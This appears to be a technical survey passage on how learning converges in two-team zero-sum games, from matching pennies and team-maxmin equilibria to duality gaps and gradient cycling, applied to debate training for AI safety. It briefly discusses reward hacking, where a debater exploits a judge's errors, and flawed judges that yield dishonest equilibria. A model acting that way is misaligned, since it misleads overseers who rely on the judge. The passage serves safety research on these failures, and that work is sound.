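# Convergence of Learning in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games and What It Means for Debate Training

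## Two-team games, learning dynamics and debate training

A two-team zero-sum game is a contest between two sides in which all members of a side receive the same payoff, and whatever one side gains the other loses. In bridge, for example, two partners share a score but can't see each other's cards, and the opposing pair tries to keep that score as low as possible. Economists and evolutionary biologists have long studied such games. They matter to AI safety because of debate training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model earns reward for convincing a judge while an opposing model earns reward for stopping it. The case for debate training depends on what happens at an equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Learning has to reach that equilibrium first, which is considerably harder when a side has more than one player.

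### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, at the same time. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second. Otherwise, the second wins 1 from the first. The amount a player receives is its payoff. This is a zero-sum game because the two payoffs always add up to zero. A player that lays down heads with certainty is using a pure strategy, while one that lays down heads with some probability is using a mixed strategy.

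A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) goes through the four cases of matching pennies to show that it has no such equilibrium in pure strategies. When both coins show heads, the second player wants to switch to tails. The first player then wants to switch to tails too, the second wants to switch back to heads, and the first wants to do the same, which returns both coins to heads and restarts the cycle.

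The players can stop switching if they use mixed strategies. Let $p$ be the probability that the first player shows heads and $q$ the probability that the second does. The first player's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is zero if either player shows heads with probability $1/2$, whatever the other does. Two fair coin flips therefore form an equilibrium. It is the only one, because if either player favours heads or tails, the opponent can exploit it.

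John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns the order in which the players commit. Suppose the first player has to announce $p$ before the second chooses. The second will pick whichever side hurts more, so the first player ends up with $-|2p-1|$, and the best it can do is announce $1/2$ and get 0. Now let the second player announce first. By the same reasoning the first player gets $|2q-1|$, which the second player can hold down to 0. The two numbers agree, and the theorem states that they agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

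$$\max_x \min_y f(x,y) = \min_y \max_x f(x,y).$$

The common number is the value of the game. Every equilibrium yields this value, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees it against any opponent. A player that has learned its half of an equilibrium is therefore guaranteed the value even against opponents it never met in training. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) recall that linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, before they turn to the team case, where this method no longer works.

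### Adding teammates

Let team A have $n$ members with mixed strategies $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and team B have $m$ members with mixed strategies $y_1, \dots, y_m$. A single function gives team A's expected payoff:

$$f(x,y) = \sum_{a,b} u(a,b) \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i(a_i) \prod_{j=1}^{m} y_j(b_j),$$

where $u(a,b)$ is the payoff when the members of the two teams make the pure choices $a$ and $b$. Every member of A adjusts its own $x_i$ to make $f$ larger. Every member of B adjusts its own $y_j$ to make $f$ smaller. With $n = m = 1$ this is the ordinary two-player game.

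The products in the formula reflect the assumption that each player randomizes privately. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, stress that "team" here means only that the members share a payoff, not that anyone directs them centrally. Randomizing privately can hurt a team even without opponents. Suppose two partners each show a coin and win 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Both showing heads is a perfect plan, and so is both showing tails. But if they mix the two plans by each independently showing heads half the time, the coins match only half the time, and their average payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

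This cannot happen to a single player, whose payoff is linear in its mixed strategy, so a mixture of two strategies earns the weighted average of their payoffs. Teammates who randomize independently lose this property, because they cannot mix between both playing heads and both playing tails by flipping separate coins. The minimax theorem requires such mixtures to be available. Without them, maximizing first and minimizing first can give different values, as Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out for this kind of strategy in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. A coin flip that both teammates see and their opponents do not would restore the missing mixtures. The literature distinguishes what a team can guarantee with such a coin (the correlated team-maxmin equilibrium) from what it can guarantee without one (the team-maxmin equilibrium).

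Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, show that a single game value is not guaranteed for any team size above one. They measure this failure by the duality gap, which is the benefit to a team of committing last.

A Nash equilibrium also guarantees less when players are on teams. Suppose two teammates earn 3 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing right is a Nash equilibrium because either player switching alone would reduce the team's payoff from 1 to 0. The definition does not consider joint switches, even though switching together would earn them 3. Kalogiannis and colleagues concede that an equilibrium of a team game can be arbitrarily bad for the team. They still defend the concept because teammates sometimes have no shared randomness, or the other side can see it, and because players do not always know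 in advance who shares their goal. Another reason to keep it is that when each model updates its own parameters on its own reward, the procedure does not test joint switches, so a Nash equilibrium is the most one can expect such learning to find.

### What it means for learning to converge

In self-play, a learner trains against other learners, often copies of the same model. The simplest learning rule is the gradient step, in which a player calculates how its payoff would change if it changed its strategy slightly while the others kept theirs fixed, then moves a little in the direction that raises its payoff. In matching pennies, the first player's payoff changes with $p$ at the rate $2(2q-1)$, so that player shows heads more often when the second player favours heads. The second player shows heads less often when the first favours heads. When all players take these steps at once, the procedure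 is called gradient descent-ascent.

In ordinary training, a model optimizes a fixed objective. In a two-team game, each player's objective shifts whenever another player changes strategy, and in general there is no single quantity that all players are jointly increasing. The strategies at the end of a run, called the last iterate, can therefore behave differently from the mean of all strategies during the run, called the average iterate.

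In fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s, the average strategy can be close to equilibrium while the last iterate is far from it. Each player counts what the opponent has played so far and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for twenty thousand rounds. By the end, each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50% and still getting closer. Yet in every round each player used a pure strategy, so an opponent who knew it would be certain to win.

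With two players, average strategies converge to equilibrium under a general condition on regret. A player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually earned. When we add the two players' regrets, their actual earnings cancel because one's gain is the other's loss. Carminati and colleagues derive that the remainder, divided by the number of rounds, is exactly the distance of the two average strategies from equilibrium. That distance therefore shrinks to zero if both players use a rule under which regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

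The last step of the derivation uses linearity, meaning that playing against a sequence of opponents gives the same average result as playing against the average opponent. This fails for teams when each member's strategy is averaged separately. If the two partners with the matching coins both show heads on odd days and tails on even days, they win every day. Averaging their strategies separately has each partner choose heads or tails at random, independently of the other, so they win only half the time. A record of the team's joint play would preserve the pattern, but the partners could act on it only with a shared signal.

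Even for two players, researchers have become more interested in last-iterate convergence, which *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) calls more robust and more desirable in applications. It matters for neural networks because a developer normally deploys the final checkpoint, and averaging the weights of many checkpoints does not average their behaviour. One way to approximate the average behaviour is to train a second network to imitate the first one's past play. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) says that last-iterate convergence usually takes considerably more work to prove, but it also gives a method for turning average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence in a large family of games.

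"The training converged" can thus mean that the strategies stopped moving, that their average settled, or that no opponent can exploit the result. The last of these is what safety arguments need, and it is the most expensive to check. Exploitability is the amount that an opponent trained specifically against a strategy can gain beyond the value of the game. A player who shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies has an exploitability of 0.2, even if its current opponent flips a fair coin and the score stays level. In the two-player case one can add up what each side would gain from its best reply:

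$$\max_i (Ay)_i - \min_j (x^\top A)_j,$$

where $A$ is the table of payoffs. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses this sum to measure progress, since it is zero exactly at equilibrium. (Confusingly, the paper calls it the "duality gap", which in the literature on teams means the advantage of committing last.)

A steady score between two teams does not by itself show that training has converged, because their strategies can keep changing while their results against each other stay flat. Kalogiannis and colleagues give an example of a game with two players on each team in which gradient descent-ascent and three standard refinements of it all fail to converge. Even at a Nash equilibrium, where no single player can gain by changing strategy alone, an opposing team might still gain if its players retrain together or have found a way to coordinate.

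### Debate training in its plainest form

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game on which debate training is based. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to settle the final point in dispute, not every fact about both places.

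The proposal depends on the claim that, in such games, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, some version of gradient descent finds an approximate equilibrium, and debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI trained without any safety measures. They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and they described one way it might fail. Both agents could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice, so that whichever agent starts lying again wins.

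*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) implements debate in a basic form. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues against the solution, and a judge, which is a smaller, frozen language model, decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward is the fraction $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1 - r$. These rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best replies.

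Real training doesn't quite match the game. Kenton and colleagues also penalize critiques that exceed a word limit, and penalizing the critic doesn't raise the proposer's reward, so only the judge's part of the reward is strictly opposed. One model plays both roles under different prompts, so a training step that improves the critic also changes the proposer, whereas in game theory each player controls its own strategy. A stable win rate could hide two strategies that are both still changing, so the researchers test proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, a procedure known as cross-play.

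Their runs gave encouraging results against reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge. This problem is separate from convergence, because a flawed judge can define a game whose equilibrium is dishonest, and even perfect convergence would then lead to dishonesty.

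### When a debating side is a team

The theory of debate mostly assumes one player per side. For example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats debate as a two-player zero-sum game and uses this to justify training by self-play. One debater's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability.

A side can come to consist of more than one player in two ways. The more obvious is to use several models, such as a researcher that gathers evidence and an advocate that presents it. Irving and colleagues considered using a fresh agent for every step, so that a later Alice has no motive to defend an earlier Alice's mistake. They noted that giving all the Alices the same score recovers the ordinary two-player debate, which is true as far as best play is concerned. But agents that share a score and choose separately are a team,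 and a team can get stuck where a single Alice would not, as the partners who both choose right do.

The less obvious way involves only one model. A player with imperfect recall, meaning one that loses information it once had, behaves like a team whose members cannot talk. Carminati and colleagues prove that merging a team into one coordinator produces a player with imperfect recall, and that assigning each of such a player's decisions to a different person produces a team. If a debater writes its rebuttal from the visible transcript alone, without the private reasoning behind its opening statement, then the model that opens and the model that rebuts are teammates in this sense, even though they share all their weights.

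We therefore need to know whether training reaches an equilibrium when each side of a debate is a team, and if it does, whether the arguments for honesty apply to that equilibrium. The minimax theorem doesn't settle either question because it covers games between two individual players.

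## What a team can guarantee with and without shared randomness

Teammates who share a source of randomness that their opponents can't see can play mixtures of joint actions that they couldn't produce by randomizing independently. A few small games show exactly how much this raises the payoff a team can guarantee, and how low that guarantee can be without shared randomness.

### The unanimity game

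In the unanimity game, the members of a team and a single adversary each lay down a coin at the same time. The team scores 1 if all its members show the same side and the adversary shows the other side. In every other case it scores 0. The adversary wants the team's score to be as low as possible. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works through the game for a team of two. (In Farina's version the adversary's coin has to match as well, which only swaps the labels on that coin.)

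Suppose $n$ members randomize independently, and member $i$ shows heads with probability $p_i$. If the adversary shows tails, the team scores with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. If the adversary shows heads, the team scores with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$. An adversary that knows every $p_i$ picks the side that makes the team less likely to score, so the team can guarantee only the smaller of these two probabilities.

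The product of the two numbers is a product of $n$ terms $p_i(1-p_i)$, each at most $1/4$, so it is at most $4^{-n}$. The smaller number can't exceed the square root of this product, so it is at most $2^{-n}$. The team reaches this bound when every member flips a fair coin. Two members can therefore guarantee 1/4, while four can guarantee only 1/16.

Farina pictures shared randomness as teammates who meet in secret before the game, write several complete plans, seal each in an envelope, and draw one at random just before play. In the unanimity game they need two envelopes, one with "everybody heads" and one with "everybody tails". The team then scores half the time, whatever the adversary does. It can't guarantee more, because an adversary that flips a fair coin will match any unanimous team half the time. The guarantee is 1/2 whether the team has two members or four.

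Teammates can share randomness without meeting. Farina notes that a common clock would be enough, since each member could use the time to seed the same random number generator. But the adversary must not see the draw. If it does, it shows the same side as the team and the score is always 0, so the team would do better with independent coins.

### Why the best independent guarantee is an equilibrium

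The idea of a best guarantee for independent teammates comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. They considered a team with a common payoff $u$ facing one adversary. A team-maxmin profile is a set of independent strategies $\bar x = (\bar x_1, \dots, \bar x_n)$ that makes the team's worst case as good as possible:

$$\min_y u(\bar x, y) = \max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) is such a profile, $\bar x$, together with an adversary strategy, $\bar y$, that forms a Nash equilibrium with it. It isn't obvious that a suitable $\bar y$ exists, because the team chose $\bar x$ for its worst case, and a member who learned the adversary's actual strategy might want to switch strategies.

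Von Stengel and Koller proved that one always exists. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives a proof that also covers games with infinitely many actions. It starts from an auxiliary game whose payoff adds up what the team would get if each member in turn were the only one to change its strategy:

$$g(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i, \bar x_{-i}, y),$$

where $\bar x_{-i}$ means that everybody except member $i$ keeps to $\bar x$. In the original game, the members' probabilities multiply each other, which is why the minimax theorem fails. Here each term contains only one member's new strategy. So $g$ is linear in the team's choices as well as in the adversary's, and the minimax theorem applies to it.

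Let $v$ be the score that $\bar x$ guarantees in the original game. In the auxiliary game $\bar x$ guarantees $nv$. Suppose some other strategies $\hat x$ guaranteed more there, say $nv + \delta$. Then let every member of the real team play $\hat x_i$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and $\bar x_i$ otherwise. Most of the time nobody departs from $\bar x$. Each member departs alone with probability of about $\varepsilon$, and the chance that two or more depart at once is only of order $\varepsilon^2$. Against every strategy of the adversary the team then gets at least

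$$(1-n\varepsilon)v + \varepsilon(nv+\delta) - C\varepsilon^2 = v + \varepsilon\delta - C\varepsilon^2$$

for some constant $C$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough this is more than $v$, which contradicts the assumption that $v$ was the best possible guarantee. So $\bar x$ is optimal in the auxiliary game too.

Let $\bar y$ be an optimal strategy for the adversary in the auxiliary game. By the minimax theorem, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are in equilibrium there, so no change in the team's strategies raises $g$. A change by member $i$ alone affects only the $i$-th term, which is the real team's payoff after that change, so no member can gain by switching alone. The adversary can't gain either, since $g(\bar x, y)$ is $n$ times $u(\bar x, y)$.

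Some of the adversary's best replies to the team's strategy may not complete an equilibrium. In the unanimity game, when the team members flip fair coins, the adversary gets the same result whatever it plays, so all its strategies are best replies. But only a fair coin completes the equilibrium, because if the adversary favoured tails, each member would do better by showing heads more often.

A TME is the best Nash equilibrium for the team. At any Nash equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, the adversary minimizes the team's payoff given $x^*$, so the team gets $\min_y u(x^*, y)$. This can't exceed $\max_x \min_y u(x, y)$, which is the team's payoff at a TME.

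Both arguments require a single adversary, whose mixed strategy enters the payoff linearly. The existence proof also works for several adversaries if they don't affect one another, because the payoff is then a sum with one term for each adversary. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) study such games in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*. When the adversaries' choices interact, as they do on a real opposing team, the payoff contains products of their probabilities and the proof fails.

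### How much a team can lose

In the two-member unanimity game, the team's best Nash equilibrium is worth 1/4 and its worst is worth 0. In the worst one, both members and the adversary show heads. If one member switches to tails, the team is split and still scores 0, so neither member gains by switching. The adversary has no reason to switch either, because 0 is the team's lowest possible score. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) use this game in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* to prove that the ratio between a team's best and worst equilibria can be infinite, even with only two teammates, two actions per player and payoffs of 0 and 1.

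A team of four can get stuck at a score of 0 whatever the adversary does. Suppose two members show heads and two show tails. The team scores 0, and if any one member switches, the split becomes three against one and the score is still 0. This is a Nash equilibrium. If both members on one side switched together, the team would be unanimous, and its score against an adversary flipping a fair coin would rise from 0 to 1/2.

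Basilico and colleagues also measure how much a team loses without shared randomness. Their measure, the price of uncorrelation, is the team's guarantee with shared randomness (the correlated team-maxmin equilibrium, or TMECor) divided by its guarantee without it. With $n$ players, including the adversary, and $m$ actions per player, this ratio is at most $m^{n-2}$. The unanimity game reaches this bound, with a ratio of $(1/2)/(1/4) = 2$ for two team members and $(1/2)/(1/16) = 8$ for four. The possible loss therefore grows exponentially with the size of the team.

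The proof that the loss is never larger converts a correlated plan into independent strategies. One member plays each action with the same probability as in the plan. Every other member plays all the actions that the plan ever assigns to it with equal probability. When payoffs are between 0 and 1, this keeps at least $1/m^{n-2}$ of the correlated guarantee.

These are worst cases. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games with random payoffs for each combination of size and number of players, and the average ratio stayed close to 1. In games with two teammates and one adversary, it settled at around 1.15 as the number of actions grew. The pattern was similar in most of the more structured families they tried. The exception was Bertrand oligopoly, a model of firms competing on price, where shared randomness seemed to matter more as the number of actions increased.

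Random payoffs are probably a poor guide to games in which a team succeeds only if its members agree. A large random payoff table usually has some good combinations of pure actions that don't depend on delicate coordination. Debaters who lose credibility with the judge whenever they contradict each other face something closer to the unanimity game.

### Generalized matching pennies

In the unanimity game, only one side is a team. Generalized matching pennies has two players on each side, and it is the game in which Kalogiannis and colleagues showed that gradient descent-ascent fails to converge. All four players show a coin. If both teams agree internally, they play ordinary matching pennies: team A wins 1 if the teams show the same side, and loses 1 if they don't. If only one team agrees internally, it wins $\omega$ from the other, where $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. If both teams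 are split, nobody wins anything. Team A's payoffs are:

| | B: both heads | B: split | B: both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: both heads** | $1$ | $\omega$ | $-1$ |
| **A: split** | $-\omega$ | $0$ | $-\omega$ |
| **A: both tails** | $-1$ | $\omega$ | $1$ |

Let the members of team A show heads with probabilities $1/2 + a_1$ and $1/2 + a_2$, and the members of team B with probabilities $1/2 + b_1$ and $1/2 + b_2$, where all four deviations from one half lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$.

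Multiplying out, team A shows two heads with probability $1/4 + (a_1+a_2)/2 + a_1a_2$ and two tails with probability $1/4 - (a_1+a_2)/2 + a_1a_2$. The difference between these is $a_1 + a_2$. Their sum, the probability that team A agrees internally, is $1/2 + 2a_1a_2$. The same formulas hold for team B. The matching-pennies part of the payoff is the product of the two differences, $(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)$. The rest is $\omega$ times the probability that only A agrees minus the probability that only B does, which equals $\omega$ times the difference between the two teams' probabilities of agreeing. Altogether:

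$$f = (a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2) + 2\omega(a_1a_2 - b_1b_2).$$

The first term is a contest between the teams. The second rewards each team for having its two members lean the same way.

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that when $0 < \omega < 1$, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which all four players flip fair coins. We can check this quickly using the formula for $f$. The payoff changes at the rate $b_1 + b_2 + 2\omega a_2$ as the first member of team A raises its probability of heads, and at the rate $b_1 + b_2 + 2\omega a_1$ as its teammate does the same.

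At an equilibrium, both members of team A must use the same probability. Suppose instead that $a_1 > a_2$. The first member can lower its probability but wouldn't gain by it, so its rate is at least zero. The second can raise its probability but wouldn't gain by it, so its rate is at most zero. Together these imply $a_1 \le a_2$, a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to team B.

The common deviations are $a$ for team A and $b$ for team B. Each member of A faces the rate $2b + 2\omega a$ and wants to increase $f$, while each member of B faces the rate $2a - 2\omega b$ and wants to decrease $f$. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, A's rate is positive, so A's members raise $a$ to $1/2$. B's rate is then at least $1 - \omega$, which is positive, so B's members want to lower $b$ and this isn't an equilibrium. If $a$ is positive and $b$ is zero or negative, B's rate is positive, so B's members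 lower $b$ to $-1/2$. A's rate is then at most $\omega - 1$, which is negative, so A's members want to lower $a$ and this isn't an equilibrium either. Relabelling heads and tails rules out negative $a$ in the same way. That leaves $a = 0$, where A's members can move in either direction, so they stay only if their rate, $2b$, is zero. Therefore $b = 0$ too, and the equilibrium payoff is 0.

At $\omega = 1$ the argument no longer works, and Kalogiannis and colleagues note that pure equilibria appear. If all four players show heads, team A gets 1, and a member of B who switches alone gains nothing because a penalty of 1 replaces the loss of 1. If A shows two heads and B two tails, A gets $-1$, and neither member of A can gain by switching alone, for the same reason. The game therefore has equilibria worth 1, 0 and $-1$ to team A, which couldn't happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

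### The equilibrium payoff is not a guarantee

Go back to $\omega$ below 1, where the unique equilibrium is worth 0, and suppose that team A has to commit to its probabilities before team B chooses. Being split can only hurt B here, so it agrees on the side that A favours less. That leaves A with

$$-|a_1+a_2| + 2\omega a_1a_2 - \frac{\omega}{2}.$$

The product $a_1a_2$ is at most $(a_1+a_2)^2/4$, and $|a_1+a_2|$ is at most 1, so the first two terms add up to at most zero. Team A does best by setting both deviations to zero, which guarantees $-\omega/2$. If team B commits first, the positions are reversed and A gets $\omega/2$. The duality gap, the advantage of committing last, is $\omega$.

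Team A's safest strategy is thus for each member to flip a fair coin, as they do at the equilibrium. This earns A 0 at the equilibrium but guarantees only $-\omega/2$, because the members of B may change strategy together. If one member of B always shows heads while its partner keeps flipping a fair coin, the payoff remains 0. But if both always show heads, they agree every time while A's members agree only half the time, and B gains $\omega/2$. A's members could gain as much at the same equilibrium by switching together.

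This can't happen to a team facing one adversary, because every deviation by the other side is a deviation by a single player, but it can still happen to the adversary. In the two-member unanimity game, the team scores 1/4 against the adversary's fair coin when the members flip their own coins, but 1/2 if both switch to heads. Iimura reports that von Stengel and Koller emphasized this weakness. Iimura also proves a restricted minimax theorem, which shows that the order of commitment doesn't matter if only one member at a time may depart from the team-maxmin profile.

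In generalized matching pennies, the gap disappears when both teams have shared randomness. Suppose team A uses a coin hidden from team B to choose between two heads and two tails. Team A then breaks even on average if team B's players choose the same side and wins $\omega$ if they choose different sides, so it guarantees at least 0 on average. Team B can do the same, so the value of the game is 0 whichever team commits first.

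If only team A has such a coin, its members can agree every time while the members of B flip separately, and A earns $\omega/2$. No member of B can improve on this alone, because its partner is flipping a fair coin and will still fail to match it half the time. To bring A back to 0, B's members would have to change their strategies together, for example by both playing heads. A team can therefore fall behind because its opponents learned to coordinate, even if none of its own members made a mistake that it could correct alone.

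### How large the gap can be

Schulman and Vazirani, in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, calculate how much the order of commitment can matter when all payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1. No gap can exceed 2 in that case. For two teams of $k$ players with two actions each, the largest possible gap is exactly

$$2\left(1 - 2^{1-k}\right).$$

This maximum is 0 for single players, 1 for two against two, 1.5 for three against three and 1.75 for four against four. Generalized matching pennies with $\omega = 1$ reaches the maximum for two against two, and the analogous game with larger teams reaches it for every $k$. With $m$ actions per player, the gap is at most $2(1 - m^{1-k})$. Some games come close to that bound as the teams grow, so in large teams committing last can turn near-certain defeat into near-certain victory.

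The gap has two parts, a defensive gap for each team. A team's defensive gap is how much worse it does when it must commit first with independent strategies than when it can use a hidden shared coin. In generalized matching pennies, each defensive gap is $\omega/2$.

The upper bound relies on a way to imitate a coordinated plan with independent randomness. Having each member play every action as often as the plan does can fail badly. Suppose the plan is for two members both to show heads 98% of the time and both to show tails 2% of the time. If each independently shows tails 2% of the time, both will show tails only once in 2,500 rounds on average, instead of once in 50. The plan fails if those rare tails were what deterred the opponents from exploiting it. Schulman and Vazirani instead have members play the rare actions more often than the plan does. If each member shows tails 10% of the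 time, both show tails 1% of the time and both show heads 81% of the time, so each pair of actions occurs at least half as often as in the plan.

They prove that $k$ independent members with two actions each can always give every joint action at least $2^{1-k}$ of its planned probability. The team therefore does as well as the plan with probability $2^{1-k}$ and gets at least $-1$ otherwise. Two members whose plan is worth 0 can guarantee at least $-1/2$, which is exactly the guarantee in generalized matching pennies at $\omega = 1$.

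Schulman and Vazirani also consider commitment orders in which members of the two teams alternate. In their extreme game, the first three commitments can be decisive. If the first two players to commit are on the same team, the other team can secure at least 1/2, however many players are still to come. In other games, the total gap is large, but swapping two players who commit consecutively changes the value only by an amount of order $1/k$. Schulman and Vazirani note that their games with large gaps are highly structured, and they leave open which natural conditions would keep the gap small.

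### The difficulty of finding a team-maxmin equilibrium

A TME is the best a team can do on its own against an adversary, but finding one is NP-hard in general. An algorithm that always found one efficiently would also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Basilico and colleagues cite a result that even approximating the team's guarantee to within $3/m^2$ is hard, for two teammates and one adversary with $m$ actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1. The exact probabilities can also be irrational, so a computer can't always write them down as fractions.

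The difficulty comes from the products of probabilities, which can give the guarantee many separate peaks as a function of the members' strategies. Reaching one peak doesn't reveal whether another is higher. The existence proof above compares $\bar x$ only with profiles very close to it, so it applies to a low peak as well as to the highest one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) shows that any profile at which small changes don't improve the team's guarantee extends to a Nash equilibrium. Against a single adversary, it is therefore easier to find some Nash equilibrium than to find the best one.

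Basilico and colleagues tried to find TMEs in their random games with a general-purpose global optimizer, allowing an hour per game. In games with two teammates and an adversary, it generally found the optimum for up to 15 actions per player. With three or four teammates, it did so only for 5 actions per player, the smallest size they tested.

They also tried a method that needs less computation, which improves one member's strategy at a time while the others stay fixed. It came very close to the optimizer's results in games with two teammates. But they prove that in the worst case it can get nothing if it starts from pure strategies. In the unanimity game, for example, if both members start with heads, the adversary can always answer with heads, and neither member can raise the guarantee above 0 by changing only its own coin. Starting from uniform strategies avoids this failure, though the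 method may still reach only a small fraction of the best guarantee.

Shared randomness makes a team's guarantee much easier to compute in games where everybody moves at once. The team acts as one player whose actions are combinations of its members' actions, and linear programming solves the resulting two-player game. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. In games with several moves and private information, such as bridge, finding the best coordinated plan is also NP-hard, though researchers have algorithms that work for some card games.

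### Choosing among the solution concepts

When a team has private shared randomness, the TMECor is the natural standard. It gives the team at least as high a payoff as the TME, and that payoff doesn't depend on who commits first. Kalogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the TMECor dominates recent work on team games, especially in applications. If teammates can also talk privately during play, they can do better still in games with hidden information, because they can share what they have seen and so act as a single player.

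Papers disagree about how often teams have such a coin. Iimura, following von Stengel and Koller, assumes that teammates who can communicate before the game but not during it can't correlate their actions. Farina's envelope example suggests they can, since a team that can talk beforehand can also randomly draw a plan beforehand. Iimura's assumption makes sense only if something prevents the draw or reveals it to the adversary. That can happen when teammates agree on their strategies once and then play many rounds without a new shared secret for each one.

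In other settings, the teammates never met. Kalogiannis and colleagues mention security games in which several uncoordinated defenders face several uncoordinated attackers, and internet providers whose customers each try to use as much bandwidth as possible. A model of evolution also motivated Schulman and Vazirani. In this model, a species is a team and its genes are the players. Each gene has variants that occur with some frequency in the population, and these frequencies are independent across genes, so the genes have no shared source of randomness.

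Kalogiannis and colleagues add that a TMECor requires the team to know the game in advance, and AI agents often don't. Such agents can agree beforehand only on a learning rule. This is a good reason not to assume that training will find a TMECor, but it doesn't rule out coordination. A developer who trains two models as a team could give both the same random number with every task, and they might learn to use it. The developer would have to hide the number from the opponents, so it couldn't go in a transcript that both sides read.

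The TME needs no shared coin, and its payoff is unique, so a team doesn't have to choose between better and worse equilibria. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose every member's strategy. Members who each look for their own best strategy may end up at the split of two heads and two tails, which they can't escape by changing strategy individually. The TME also assumes that all team members have the same payoff. According to *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025), most work on adversarial team games makes this assumption. Models that earn separate bonuses for their own contributions would not satisfy it.

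Nash equilibrium is the weakest requirement on the players, but it can still be hard to reach. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding one with two players on each side is as hard as in games with no team structure. Once a team has reached one, retraining its opponents one at a time isn't enough to measure its exploitability. In generalized matching pennies, that test would show no gain, although the two opponents can win $\omega/2$ by switching together.

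## Why gradient learning can spiral away from equilibrium in team games

Players at a Nash equilibrium have no reason to move, so gradient descent-ascent stays there if it starts there. Players who start slightly away from it may never reach it. In two-player matching pennies, they circle the equilibrium, and simple changes to the learning rule make them converge. In generalized matching pennies, the reward for agreeing with a teammate makes them spiral outward instead, and the same changes often fail to stop this.

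### Circling in two-player matching pennies

Let the two players show heads with probabilities $1/2 + a$ and $1/2 + b$, so that the first player's expected payoff is $4ab$. If both players continuously adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own payoff, the deviations change at the rates

$$a' = 4b, \qquad b' = -4a.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $a^2 + b^2$, changes at the rate $2aa' + 2bb' = 8ab - 8ab = 0$, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

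Their average strategies do converge. Since $b = a'/4$, the average of $b$ over a time $T$ is $(a(T) - a(0))/(4T)$. The numerator can't exceed 1, so the average shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and the same reasoning works for $a$.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that this circling is typical of two-player zero-sum games. They studied a family of rules in which each player chooses the strategy that maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty for lopsided strategies. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its accumulated payoff. If the game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, then in continuous time almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different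 penalties.

The proof has two parts. First, the motion preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. A path could still drift towards the edge, where very different accumulated payoffs give almost the same strategy. Second, another quantity stays constant, which prevents this drift. In matching pennies under multiplicative weights, that quantity is $p(1-p)q(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two probabilities of heads. It is largest at the equilibrium, so players who start with a smaller value can't reach it. Their average regret still falls in proportion to $1/t$, so low regret isn't evidence that the strategies are converging.

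Actual training moves in discrete steps, which carry the players away from the equilibrium. With step size $\eta$, each update multiplies $a^2 + b^2$ by $1 + 16\eta^2$, because a straight step tangent to a circle ends just outside it. Smaller steps slow this drift but never reverse it. At $\eta = 0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, and players who start 0.1 away from the equilibrium are 0.5 away after about 82 steps.

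### How prediction damps the motion

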